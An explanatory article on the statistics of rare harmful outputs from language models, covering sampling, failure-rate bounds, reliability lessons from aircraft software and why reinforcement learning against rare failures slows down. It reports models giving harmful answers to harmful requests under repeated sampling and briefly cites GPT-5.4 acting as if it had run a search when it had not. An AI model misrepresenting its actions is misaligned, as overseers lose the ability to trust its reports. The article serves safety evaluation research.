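# Can a model's own samples reveal and suppress its rarest dangerous outputs?

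## How a model's own outputs become examples of what it must not do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a lot of text, then train it further to be helpful and to avoid harmful answers. They need examples of harmful answers for the second stage and for checking whether it worked, and the easiest way to get them is from the model itself. They run it on many prompts, mark the bad responses, and use those to measure the model or change it. This works well for frequent mistakes, but a mistake that occurs once in ten million responses will almost never be among the examples, even though users of a popular system will encounter it every day. Whether sampling can find such rare mistakes depends on how a model assigns probabilities to what it writes.

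### Probabilities, samples and judges

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. It scores every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

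*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a language model as a probability measure on sequences of tokens. The model gives every response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate this probability for any response, including one the model has never produced.

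Drawing responses in this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature changes how often less likely words are drawn. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Temperature divides every score before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 (the paper gives a rougher 0.90) and that of "car" drops to about 0.02. At 2, the probabilities are closer together, and "car" is drawn about one time in five.

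A greedy decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so a developer who tests with one sees only one response per prompt. A sampling decoder can pick a lower-ranked token, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, because the other tokens keep a positive probability. Lowering the temperature shrinks those probabilities, but not to zero. Some systems cut off the least likely tokens at each step, which rules out certain sequences. But a rare response need not contain a rare token. Seven choices in a row, each with probability one in ten, make a sequence with probability one in ten million.

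Any particular long response is improbable, even a harmless one, so the relevant quantity is the total probability of all bad responses. A judge, which may be a person, a small classifier or another language model, decides which responses count as bad. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. At OpenAI, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models read real conversations and rate each problem they found from 0 to 7. More capable judges came closer to human experts' severity ratings.

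The judge and threshold define what counts as a failure, so changing the threshold changes the failure's probability. The judge's errors also matter more as the failure gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, and the failure occurs once in ten million responses, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every true case.

### What it can mean to cover a failure

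Call the model under examination the target model. With a judge in place, two different probabilities describe how often it fails. Query risk belongs to one fixed prompt. It is the probability that the target model gives a bad output to that prompt, and in the notation of Angell and colleagues it comes to

Q(c) = Σ p(x | c) · h(x; c),

where c is the prompt, the sum runs over all possible outputs x, p(x | c) is the probability of the output, and h is 1 if the judge calls it bad and 0 otherwise. Population risk is the probability of a bad output when the prompt is itself a random draw from some stated distribution D, such as last month's traffic:

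R = Σ D(c) · Q(c), summed over all prompts c.

Population risk can change while the model stays exactly the same, simply because people start asking different things.

Query risk is easy to overlook because a test that takes one answer per prompt makes every prompt look either safe or unsafe. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without any trick to get around the training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% when it was sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1.0. For Olmo-3-7B, the most reliable of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama could therefore produce a harmful response, at a low probability, to most of the requests it had appeared to refuse.

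A developer who claims that testing or training "covers" a failure could mean that it has been *seen* (someone has found an example), *measured* (someone has estimated its probability), or *suppressed* (its probability has gone down). These don't always occur together. A red-teamer, who deliberately attacks a system to find its failures before others do, may see a failure within an hour without knowing how often ordinary users encounter it. Estimating how often it happens doesn't change the model. Training on other examples can also suppress an output that nobody has seen, if its effects happen to generalize.

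### Training on the model's own failures

A self-sampled negative is an output drawn from the model itself, judged bad, and used as an example of what the model must not produce. Such examples most often come from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a judge gives each response a number (the reward), and a training step makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest versions, REINFORCE, which subtracts a baseline, usually an average reward, from each response's reward. The update raises the response's log-probability in proportion to the difference, or lowers it if the difference is negative. It therefore directly lowers the probability of a bad response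 only when that response appears in the sample, so the training signal weakens as a failure gets rarer.

Where failures are plentiful, training against them can produce most of the improvement. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two small models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and in one condition used only the wrong attempts. After this training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0% of the test problems on a single attempt, compared with 93.9% after training with GRPO, a standard algorithm that uses both right and wrong attempts. Mathematics suits this method, though, because wrong answers are common and a program can check them.

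Preference training uses pairs of responses instead of rewards. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of a chosen response relative to a rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. The pairs usually come from human or AI annotators. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024), Liu, Song and colleagues used no annotators and took the rejected responses from the model itself. They sampled 32 or 64 responses to each prompt, compared each with a reference answer using a text-similarity model, and used some of the least similar as the rejected responses. On a safety dataset, one rejected response per prompt gave a win rate of 82.3% and sixteen gave 85.5%, while DPO on the dataset's original pairs gave 80.7%. The method rejects responses only for being unlike the reference answer, so most of them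 may be clumsy but harmless, and dangerous ones get no special weight.

Another approach from the same year was to ask the model for bad behaviour outright. In *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that a popular preference dataset contained few really bad responses. The two responses in a pair differed by more than five points on their reward model's scale in less than 0.5% of pairs. Their method, NEAT, precedes the user's question with an instruction to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot". A reward model scores the output together with existing responses to the same question, and training penalises the worst of them.

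This produces plenty of negatives, but they come from a model given an instruction that users don't include with their questions. A response that is common with that instruction may be next to impossible without it, and a failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary conversations may look nothing like the model's imitation of a harmful chatbot. Counting bad responses under the negative prompt also doesn't give an estimate of their rate in normal use. NEAT can therefore reveal more failures, but they may not be the ones that occur when users talk to the deployed model.

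Large commercial systems are still trained on their own sampled responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI built into GPT-5. For each safety-related prompt, one reward model scores the sampled response for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A milder violation loses only part of the reward, so the reward distinguishes a borderline answer from a disastrous one. The training still scores only responses that the model happened to give.

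OpenAI also uses sampled outputs for measurement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which staff take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. Grader models then count the misbehaviour. This estimates population risk, with the previous model's traffic as the distribution of prompts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, and for most kinds of misbehaviour the forecasts were reasonably close to the rates after release. However, the team forecast a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 for GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues attributed that error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

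A sample may contain no examples of rarer behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and adds that a million-sample run is unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

### Unusual prompts and unusual outputs

A failure rate of one in ten million, which would be good for most products, still means a hundred failures a day for a language model that gives a billion responses a day. Language models answer billions of queries a day, and by July 2026 OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A hundred failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude replies, but an emergency if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

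A failure can be rare because the model very seldom answers an ordinary prompt badly, or because hardly anyone sends the prompt on which it reliably fails. The population risk can be the same in both cases. It is one in a billion if every prompt has a query risk of one in a billion, and also if the only prompt that fails does so every time and makes up a billionth of the traffic. Real failures often mix the two, since some prompts have a much higher query risk than others but don't always fail.

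An invented example keeps the two apart. Imagine a model that receives a billion prompts a day and answers each of them once. Before release, its developer draws 100,000 prompts from the same traffic, samples one response to each, and passes everything to a judge that makes no mistakes. The model has three failures:

| Failure | When it occurs | Population risk | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
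| A | Once in 1,000 responses to ordinary prompts | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| B | Once in 10 million responses to ordinary prompts, in many different wordings | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| C | Almost always on one prompt in a billion, never on any other | About 1 in a billion | About 1 |

The developer can expect around a hundred examples of failure A, enough to estimate its rate and train against it, but will almost certainly see neither B nor C. These two are missing for different reasons. Sampling an ordinary prompt enough times would eventually produce B but never C, because C's query risk on that prompt is exactly zero. A single response to the one prompt that triggers C would almost certainly reveal it. No prompt triggers B as reliably, and because B comes in many wordings, the first example found may not look much like the next.

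## How many samples it takes to see a rare output

Suppose every response has the same probability p of being bad, and no response affects another. One response is then acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n responses are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a sample of n contains at least one bad response, or hit, is therefore

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), so the result depends only on np, the expected number of hits. A sample with one expected hit has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample three times as large. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model with a failure probability of one in a million receives a million queries a day. It produces one harmful output a day on average, but about 37% of days have none.

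The developer in the three-failure example drew 100,000 responses from ordinary traffic, with these prospects:

| Failure | Expected hits in 100,000 responses | Chance of at least one hit | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Practically certain | 3,000 |
| B | 0.01 | 1% | 30 million |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 3 billion |

The last column assumes a fresh prompt for every response, since repeating an ordinary prompt would never produce C.

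A single hit shows that a failure exists, but measuring its rate takes many more. Plain sampling estimates p as the number of hits divided by n. The standard deviation of this estimate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is how far it typically falls from the true rate. Dividing by p gives the relative error, about 1/√(np). With 100 expected hits, the developer's estimate for failure A will typically be off by 10%. For B the relative error is 1,000%. The developer would estimate B's rate as zero 99 times out of 100, and otherwise almost always as one in 100,000, which is a hundred times too high. Reducing the error to 10% would take a billion responses for B and 100 billion for C.

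For the same reason, a perfect benchmark score is weak evidence of reliability. A model that fails once in 10,000 questions has a 90% chance of a perfect score on a test of 1,000 questions, and a model that fails a tenth as often has a 99% chance. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a more efficient sampling method on mathematics problems and found that models with indistinguishable benchmark accuracy can have substantially different failure rates.

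### What a clean sample rules out

Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a formula now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3/n. The rule follows from the hit formula, since setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives about 3.0/n.

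Ten thousand clean responses are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a day in a system that gives a billion responses a day. In the three-failure example, a sample of 100,000 responses without B or C puts the upper limit for each at 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times B's true rate and 30,000 times C's. The true rate can be anywhere below the limit. The 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of samples of that size would be clean. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on how plausible different rates were before the test.

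The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to any number of hits. Its upper end is the rate at which the probability of seeing that many hits or fewer is α/2, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing that many or more is α/2, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Ten hits in 10,000 responses give an interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. With no hits in n responses, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). For 10,000 clean responses, the upper end is 3.7 in 10,000, slightly higher than under the rule of three because only half of the interval's 5% error probability is assigned to the upper end.

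In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) computed 99% intervals for the probability of a harmful response from one model on one prompt at two temperatures. At 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the interval changed abruptly as these responses appeared. A sample with no harmful responses is therefore evidence only about the settings that produced it.

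To lower the upper limit on the rate of failure B to one in ten million, the developer would need 30 million responses without it. But if B occurs at exactly that rate, the model has only a 5% chance of producing 30 million responses without it. The developer can therefore expect to pass the test only if the true rate is well below one in ten million.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

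The experiment by Angell and colleagues with 313 harmful requests applied plain sampling to fixed prompts, and took more than three million responses per model. The full results give the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
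| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both decoding method and number of answers. Decoding can't explain the whole increase, though, because the share rose steadily with the number of samples at a fixed temperature.

The ranking of the models also changed with repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy answers. When sampled repeatedly, Llama at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. By the hit formula, the expected share of requests with a harmful response after n samples is the average of 1 − (1 − Q(c))^n over all requests c, where Q(c) is the query risk. With few samples, only requests with a high query risk contribute much to this average. With 10,000, a request with a query risk of one in 1,000 will almost certainly get a harmful response. A model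 with slight risks on many requests can therefore look safer than another after a few samples and less safe after many. For people who ask once, the safer model is the one with the lower average query risk, but it may not be safer against someone who can ask thousands of times and needs only one harmful response.

The requests that never drew a harmful response in 10,000 attempts may still have a query risk of up to about 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling, which draws from a less safe version of the model, and estimated Phi-4's risk on one request at 5 in a trillion. Ten thousand ordinary samples would have about a 5 in 100 million chance of including such a failure. The judge's errors also matter. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of safe requests would seem to have drawn a harmful response in 10,000 attempts.

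### Kinds of failure that have not appeared

The rule of three applies to a failure that somebody has already defined. The Good-Turing method estimates the total probability of all the kinds of output missing from a sample, including those nobody has thought of. Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma codes in the Second World War (Böhme, 2018, *STADS*), and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size n.

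The estimate works because kinds that appear once are much like those that narrowly missed appearing. A kind with probability pᵢ is absent from the sample with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so it adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n to the expected unseen probability. It appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing that by n gives pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which differs from the first expression by one factor of 1 − pᵢ. Summed over all kinds, these differences make the estimate too high by at most 1/n on average, according to a result that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites.

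Suppose a reviewer sorts 100,000 sampled responses by kind, counting all acceptable responses as one kind, and finds twelve kinds of bad response that appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next response will be bad in a new way is 12/100,000, or 0.00012. At that rate, a billion responses a day would include about 120,000 bad responses of kinds the reviewer has never seen.

The estimate is rough. For this sample, the error bound that the same paper gives, due to McAllester and Ortiz, guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.016 of the true value at 95% confidence, a margin over a hundred times the estimate itself. The bound covers the worst case, and the typical error is much smaller. However, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which applies the method to what language models know, warns of "extremely high variance" and uses a smoothed version instead.

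The estimate also can't detect anything much rarer than 1/n. In the three-failure example, the developer sees failure A about a hundred times and almost certainly sees no kind exactly once, which makes the Good-Turing estimate zero. The true unseen probability is about one in ten million, so the absolute error is tiny, but the estimate misses about a hundred failures a day. The estimate also depends on how outputs are sorted into kinds. If every distinct wording counted as its own kind, nearly every long response would be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would be close to 1.

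Böhme applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find security holes. Even before a fuzzer finds any holes, the number of execution paths taken by only one input can be used to estimate the chance that the next input will take a new path. If any new hole would lie on a new path, this is also an upper estimate of the chance of finding a new hole. A similar approach could work for a language model if a reviewer sorted its responses by behaviour and a new failure would always look like a new behaviour. But the estimate holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, and the method assumes that the sampling strategy stays roughly the same throughout. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appear in a machine learning system's data, but too seldom to support reliable predictions.

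Good-Turing doesn't measure severity. A singleton counts the same whether it is a spelling mistake or instructions for a weapon, and the unseen kinds may be more or less harmful than the seen ones. This matters because a model's expected harm is the sum of each failure's probability times its severity. If each occurrence of failure A does 1 unit of harm, B 100,000 and C 100 million, then in a day of a billion responses A causes a million units of harm, B ten million and C, on average, a hundred million. The developer's sample contains many examples of A, which accounts for less than 1% of the total harm.

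These severities are invented, but in general an unseen failure outweighs a seen one if it is worse by a larger factor than it is rarer. For B compared with A, that factor is 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give possible examples for systems that act on a user's behalf, such as deleting a production database or executing an irreversible financial transaction.

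Multiplying each severity by the upper limit from the rule of three always ranks the most severe failure first, because 100,000 clean responses give every failure that someone can imagine the same probability of 3 in 100,000. In the example, C would appear a thousand times as harmful as B, when the true ratio is ten. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection to using upper 95% limits in decisions, and recommends using all the available information about how likely the event was before the test.

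### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had this argument decades ago about life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA applied the hit formula to systems whose allowed failure probability is between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. At one in a billion per ten-hour mission, a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

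Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could repair each bug as they found it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 in 10^15. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults causing the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

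Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate should conclude from a perfect test record. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a thousand hours without failure give only an even chance of another thousand. If the same formula applies to responses, a model that has given 100,000 responses without a particular failure has about a one in 10,000 chance of giving the next billion without it.

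This argument applies only partly to language models. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than users do, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once without waiting for real conversations. The 30 million responses that give a 95% chance of seeing failure B amount to 3% of one day's use in the example, which would be expensive but possible. Failure C would take three full days' worth of responses, and a failure ten times rarer would take a month's worth, so the test soon needs as much computing power as the service itself. Faster testing also makes the results depend more on the judge, which serves as the "oracle" that decides if an answer is right. Looking back at Butler and Finelli's argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers had made very long tests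 feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now limited what anyone could claim.

### Evidence from how a system was built

Airlines nevertheless fly aircraft whose software nobody has tested for a million years, and few would call this reckless. The justification is that testers don't start without an opinion. They know how engineers designed the software, who checked it and how similar products have performed. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, showed how such knowledge can support a much stronger conclusion than testing. Let P₀ be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without failure is then

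P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. If careful development justifies 99% confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults, then the fleet has at least a 99% chance of never having a dangerous software failure in its lifetime, even over a billion flights.

Testing still matters in case a fault exists. A new aircraft type may make only about a thousand test flights, far too few to support a claim about a billion. Rushby and colleagues argued that certifiers need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without failure, they count as evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops a cautious version of this reasoning.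 An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below some value, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

This reply is much weaker for a language model, because the first term is nearly zero. Software can be free of a fault, but a model that samples its tokens usually gives every continuation some positive probability. Nazeri and colleagues observe that the probability of a harmful output is "rarely exactly zero". A developer could instead argue that it is negligible. At a billion responses a day, a failure rate of one in ten trillion would give a 96% chance of a year without failure. But testing couldn't show that the rate is that low, so the developer would need some other reason to believe it.

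For aircraft software, the reason comes largely from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this tradition requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that engineers consider this infeasible for machine learning. A good record with earlier models doesn't make up for the lack of understanding. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began without an opinion should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%, assuming the new product is like the old ones. For language models, it would also be hard to establish that the earlier ones had succeeded.

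A gradual release could serve the same purpose as an aircraft's first six months, but a harmful answer in a private conversation may never be noticed, unlike a crash. The calculations also assume independent trials. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines prior beliefs with test results to estimate the chance of n failure-free tasks. It excludes long conversations and agents with memory or tools because each step affects the next. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably.

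The argument from design works better for the ordinary software around a model. A model without the password to a database can't delete the database, whatever tokens it samples, and engineers can examine the access controls as they examine other critical software. But this argument covers only actions that pass through such a control, so it doesn't help with failure B if the harm is in the text of the answer.

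## Why training on sampled failures slows down as they become rare

The slowdown follows from the average update in REINFORCE, the simple reinforcement learning algorithm from the first section:

E[(r(x) − b) · ∇log p(x | c)],

where E is the average over responses x that the model gives to a prompt c, r(x) is the response's reward, b is the baseline, and ∇log p(x | c) is the change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of x fastest. Each sampled response adds its own term, so training pushes a bad response down directly only after drawing it. Zhao and colleagues point out two indirect effects. Raising the probability of other responses leaves less for the bad one, and lowering similar responses may lower it too.

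A model with only two possible responses shows how slow the direct effect becomes. The bad response has probability p and a reward of −1, and the acceptable one has a reward of 0. If the acceptable response has a fixed score of 0 and the bad one has a score s, softmax gives p = e^s/(1 + e^s). Each update samples one response and uses a step size of 1 and no baseline. Sampling the acceptable response changes nothing because its reward is 0, while sampling the bad one lowers s by 1 − p, which is nearly 1 when p is small.

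Since a bad response comes up with probability p, the average change in s is −p(1 − p). A small change in s changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The average change in p is therefore roughly

Δp ≈ −p²(1 − p)² ≈ −p².

One factor of p comes from how seldom the bad response appears, and the other from the fact that lowering a score takes less off a small probability than off a large one. If p falls by p² per update, then 1/p rises by 1 per update, and after t updates a failure that started at p₀ has a probability of about

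p = 1/(1/p₀ + t).

For large t this is simply 1/t. Each sampled failure divides p by about 2.7, so a thousandfold reduction always takes about seven of them, but the wait between them keeps growing:

| Fall in the failure's probability | Failures needed | Updates with ordinary sampling | Updates if every one contains the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | About 7 | About 1 million | About 7 |
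| 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | About 7 | About 1 billion | About 7 |

The formula approximates a handful of sudden drops with a smooth curve. The average waits add up to about 640,000 updates for the first row, including about 400,000 spent waiting for the seventh failure.

Suppose the developer in the three-failure example trains this way on a million prompts from ordinary traffic, and treats each failure as a single response with its own score, s. Failure A falls from one in 1,000 to about one in a million. Failure B has a 90% chance of never appearing, in which case it stays at one in ten million. The prompt that triggers failure C has about a one in 1,000 chance of appearing. Even if it does, the update will be small, because a bad response lowers s by only 1 − p, which is 0.01 if the model fails on that prompt 99% of the time.

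The calculation assumes a perfect judge, a constant step size and one response per update. Its most important assumption is that training on one response doesn't generalise to others. It gives the bad response its own score, whereas in a real network all responses share parameters. Adding a baseline makes little difference. If the baseline b is the average reward, −p, each acceptable response lowers s by p². About 1/p acceptable responses occur between bad ones, so together they lower s by about p, compared with about 1 for a bad response.

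### The same rate in theory

The slowdown would occur even without the randomness of sampling. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed training that uses the exact average over all actions instead of a sample. They gave each action its own score and proved that the shortfall from the best possible average reward falls as 1/t. They also proved that it can't fall faster, because with learning rates of up to 1 the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the second best. In the two-response model, Δ is 1 and the shortfall is p, so p is eventually at least 1/(6t), consistent with the 1/t above.

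The average reward counts a failure in proportion to its probability, so eliminating a failure that is already rare barely raises the average. A developer who could average over every possible response instead of sampling would therefore face the same slowdown.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, found the same rate when each update uses a single sampled action. A bandit is a problem with one decision and several possible actions, whose rewards the learner discovers by trying them. The slowness is useful in bandits because no action's probability falls faster than about 1/t, so the algorithm tries every action infinitely often and doesn't permanently abandon a good one. But if one of the actions is a dangerous response, the same result means the model will keep producing it, at longer and longer intervals.

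Larger steps help up to a point. *Small steps no more* (2025) simulated a four-action bandit for a million updates, with ten runs at each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, ten times as many updates cut the shortfall to roughly a tenth. At higher rates, most runs improved faster, but one of the ten runs at 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still far from the best action at the end.

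*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives an adaptive step size for exact gradients that reduces the shortfall by a constant factor per update. In the two-response model, this step size would grow like 1/p as the failure rate p falls. With sampled responses and a failure rate of one in a million, training would typically change nothing for about a million updates and then lower the score by a million in a single update.

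For actions that share features, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on those features, the average shortfall over T updates falls at least as fast as ln(T)/T. This is an upper limit, so progress could be faster when failures resemble each other, but the result doesn't guarantee that.

In practice, the rate of bad responses may stop falling well before it reaches the very low values that the 1/t curve predicts. To keep the model's language fluent and varied, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the best model under such a penalty, in which each response x has a probability proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/k), where p₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and k is the strength of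 the penalty. If a bad response has a reward ten points below an acceptable one and k is 2, the value in their larger experiment, the best model reduces the odds of the bad response relative to the acceptable one by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Reducing them further would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward.

### Avoiding a catastrophe and then forgetting it

In the two-response model, p can only fall, but in a real network, training on other prompts may raise it again, and the correction comes only when the failure reappears. If the rest of training raised s by 0.001 per update, p would settle at about one in 1,000, where the sampled failures would cancel that drift. Keeping p at one in ten million would require s to drift upward by no more than one ten-millionth per update.

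Researchers saw something similar in game-playing agents a decade ago. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each available action. They designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns more reward for standing higher but falls off by going too far. The agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but as training continued, it began always moving uphill and fell off again. In another simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent kept having catastrophes at a constant rate.

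Lipton and colleagues attribute this to changes in the training data. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, they make up a vanishing share of its experience, and the network forgets them. A large negative reward doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect once the bad episodes drop out of the stored data.

The proposed remedy was a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, however rare the dangerous ones have become, and its prediction counts as a penalty for the agent. With this addition, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agent lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest, another Atari game, it lost them about as often as before while scoring higher.

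Storing bad examples may not be enough. When they trained the original agent more often on remembered catastrophes, it did no better. They suspect that the agent needs a warning some distance before the catastrophe. The experiments show that a low failure rate at one point in training may not last, but they used small agents with a different learning algorithm, so a language model might forget faster or slower.

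### Counting only the worst responses

If average reward neglects rare failures, one remedy is to optimise something else. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average reward of the worst α share of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)],

where Z is the reward and VaR_α(Z), the value at risk, is the cut-off below which a share α of outcomes falls. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at α = 0.01 only the worst 1% counts. Very good responses can then no longer make up for very bad ones.

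*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B. The method ranks sampled responses by reward and updates the model on the lowest-ranked ones. Models trained this way handled negative or toxic prompts better than conventionally trained models, and also performed better on the full set of prompts.

Training this way wastes most of the sample. At α = 0.01, only ten of every 1,000 responses affect the update. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/α. The model also can't learn from the good responses, a problem known as "blindness to success".

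In the two-response model, while p is greater than α, the worst α share consists entirely of bad responses, so its average reward (CVaR) stays at −1 even if p falls slightly. Once p is below α, CVaR equals −p/α, and the average change in p is about −p²/α. At α = 0.01, this is a hundred times faster than training on average reward, but p still falls as 1/t.

Newer methods waste less data. *Return Capping* (2025) caps high returns instead of discarding the episodes that produced them, so all the data can stay in use. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term for the cut-off itself, and every sample contributes to that term. But neither method can add a rare failure to a sample that doesn't contain one. If 1,000 responses include nothing dangerous, the worst ten will be clumsy but harmless. For failure B to make up a tenth of the tail, α would have to be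 one in a million. The developer would then have to draw ten million responses to get a tail of ten, which would include one case of B on average.

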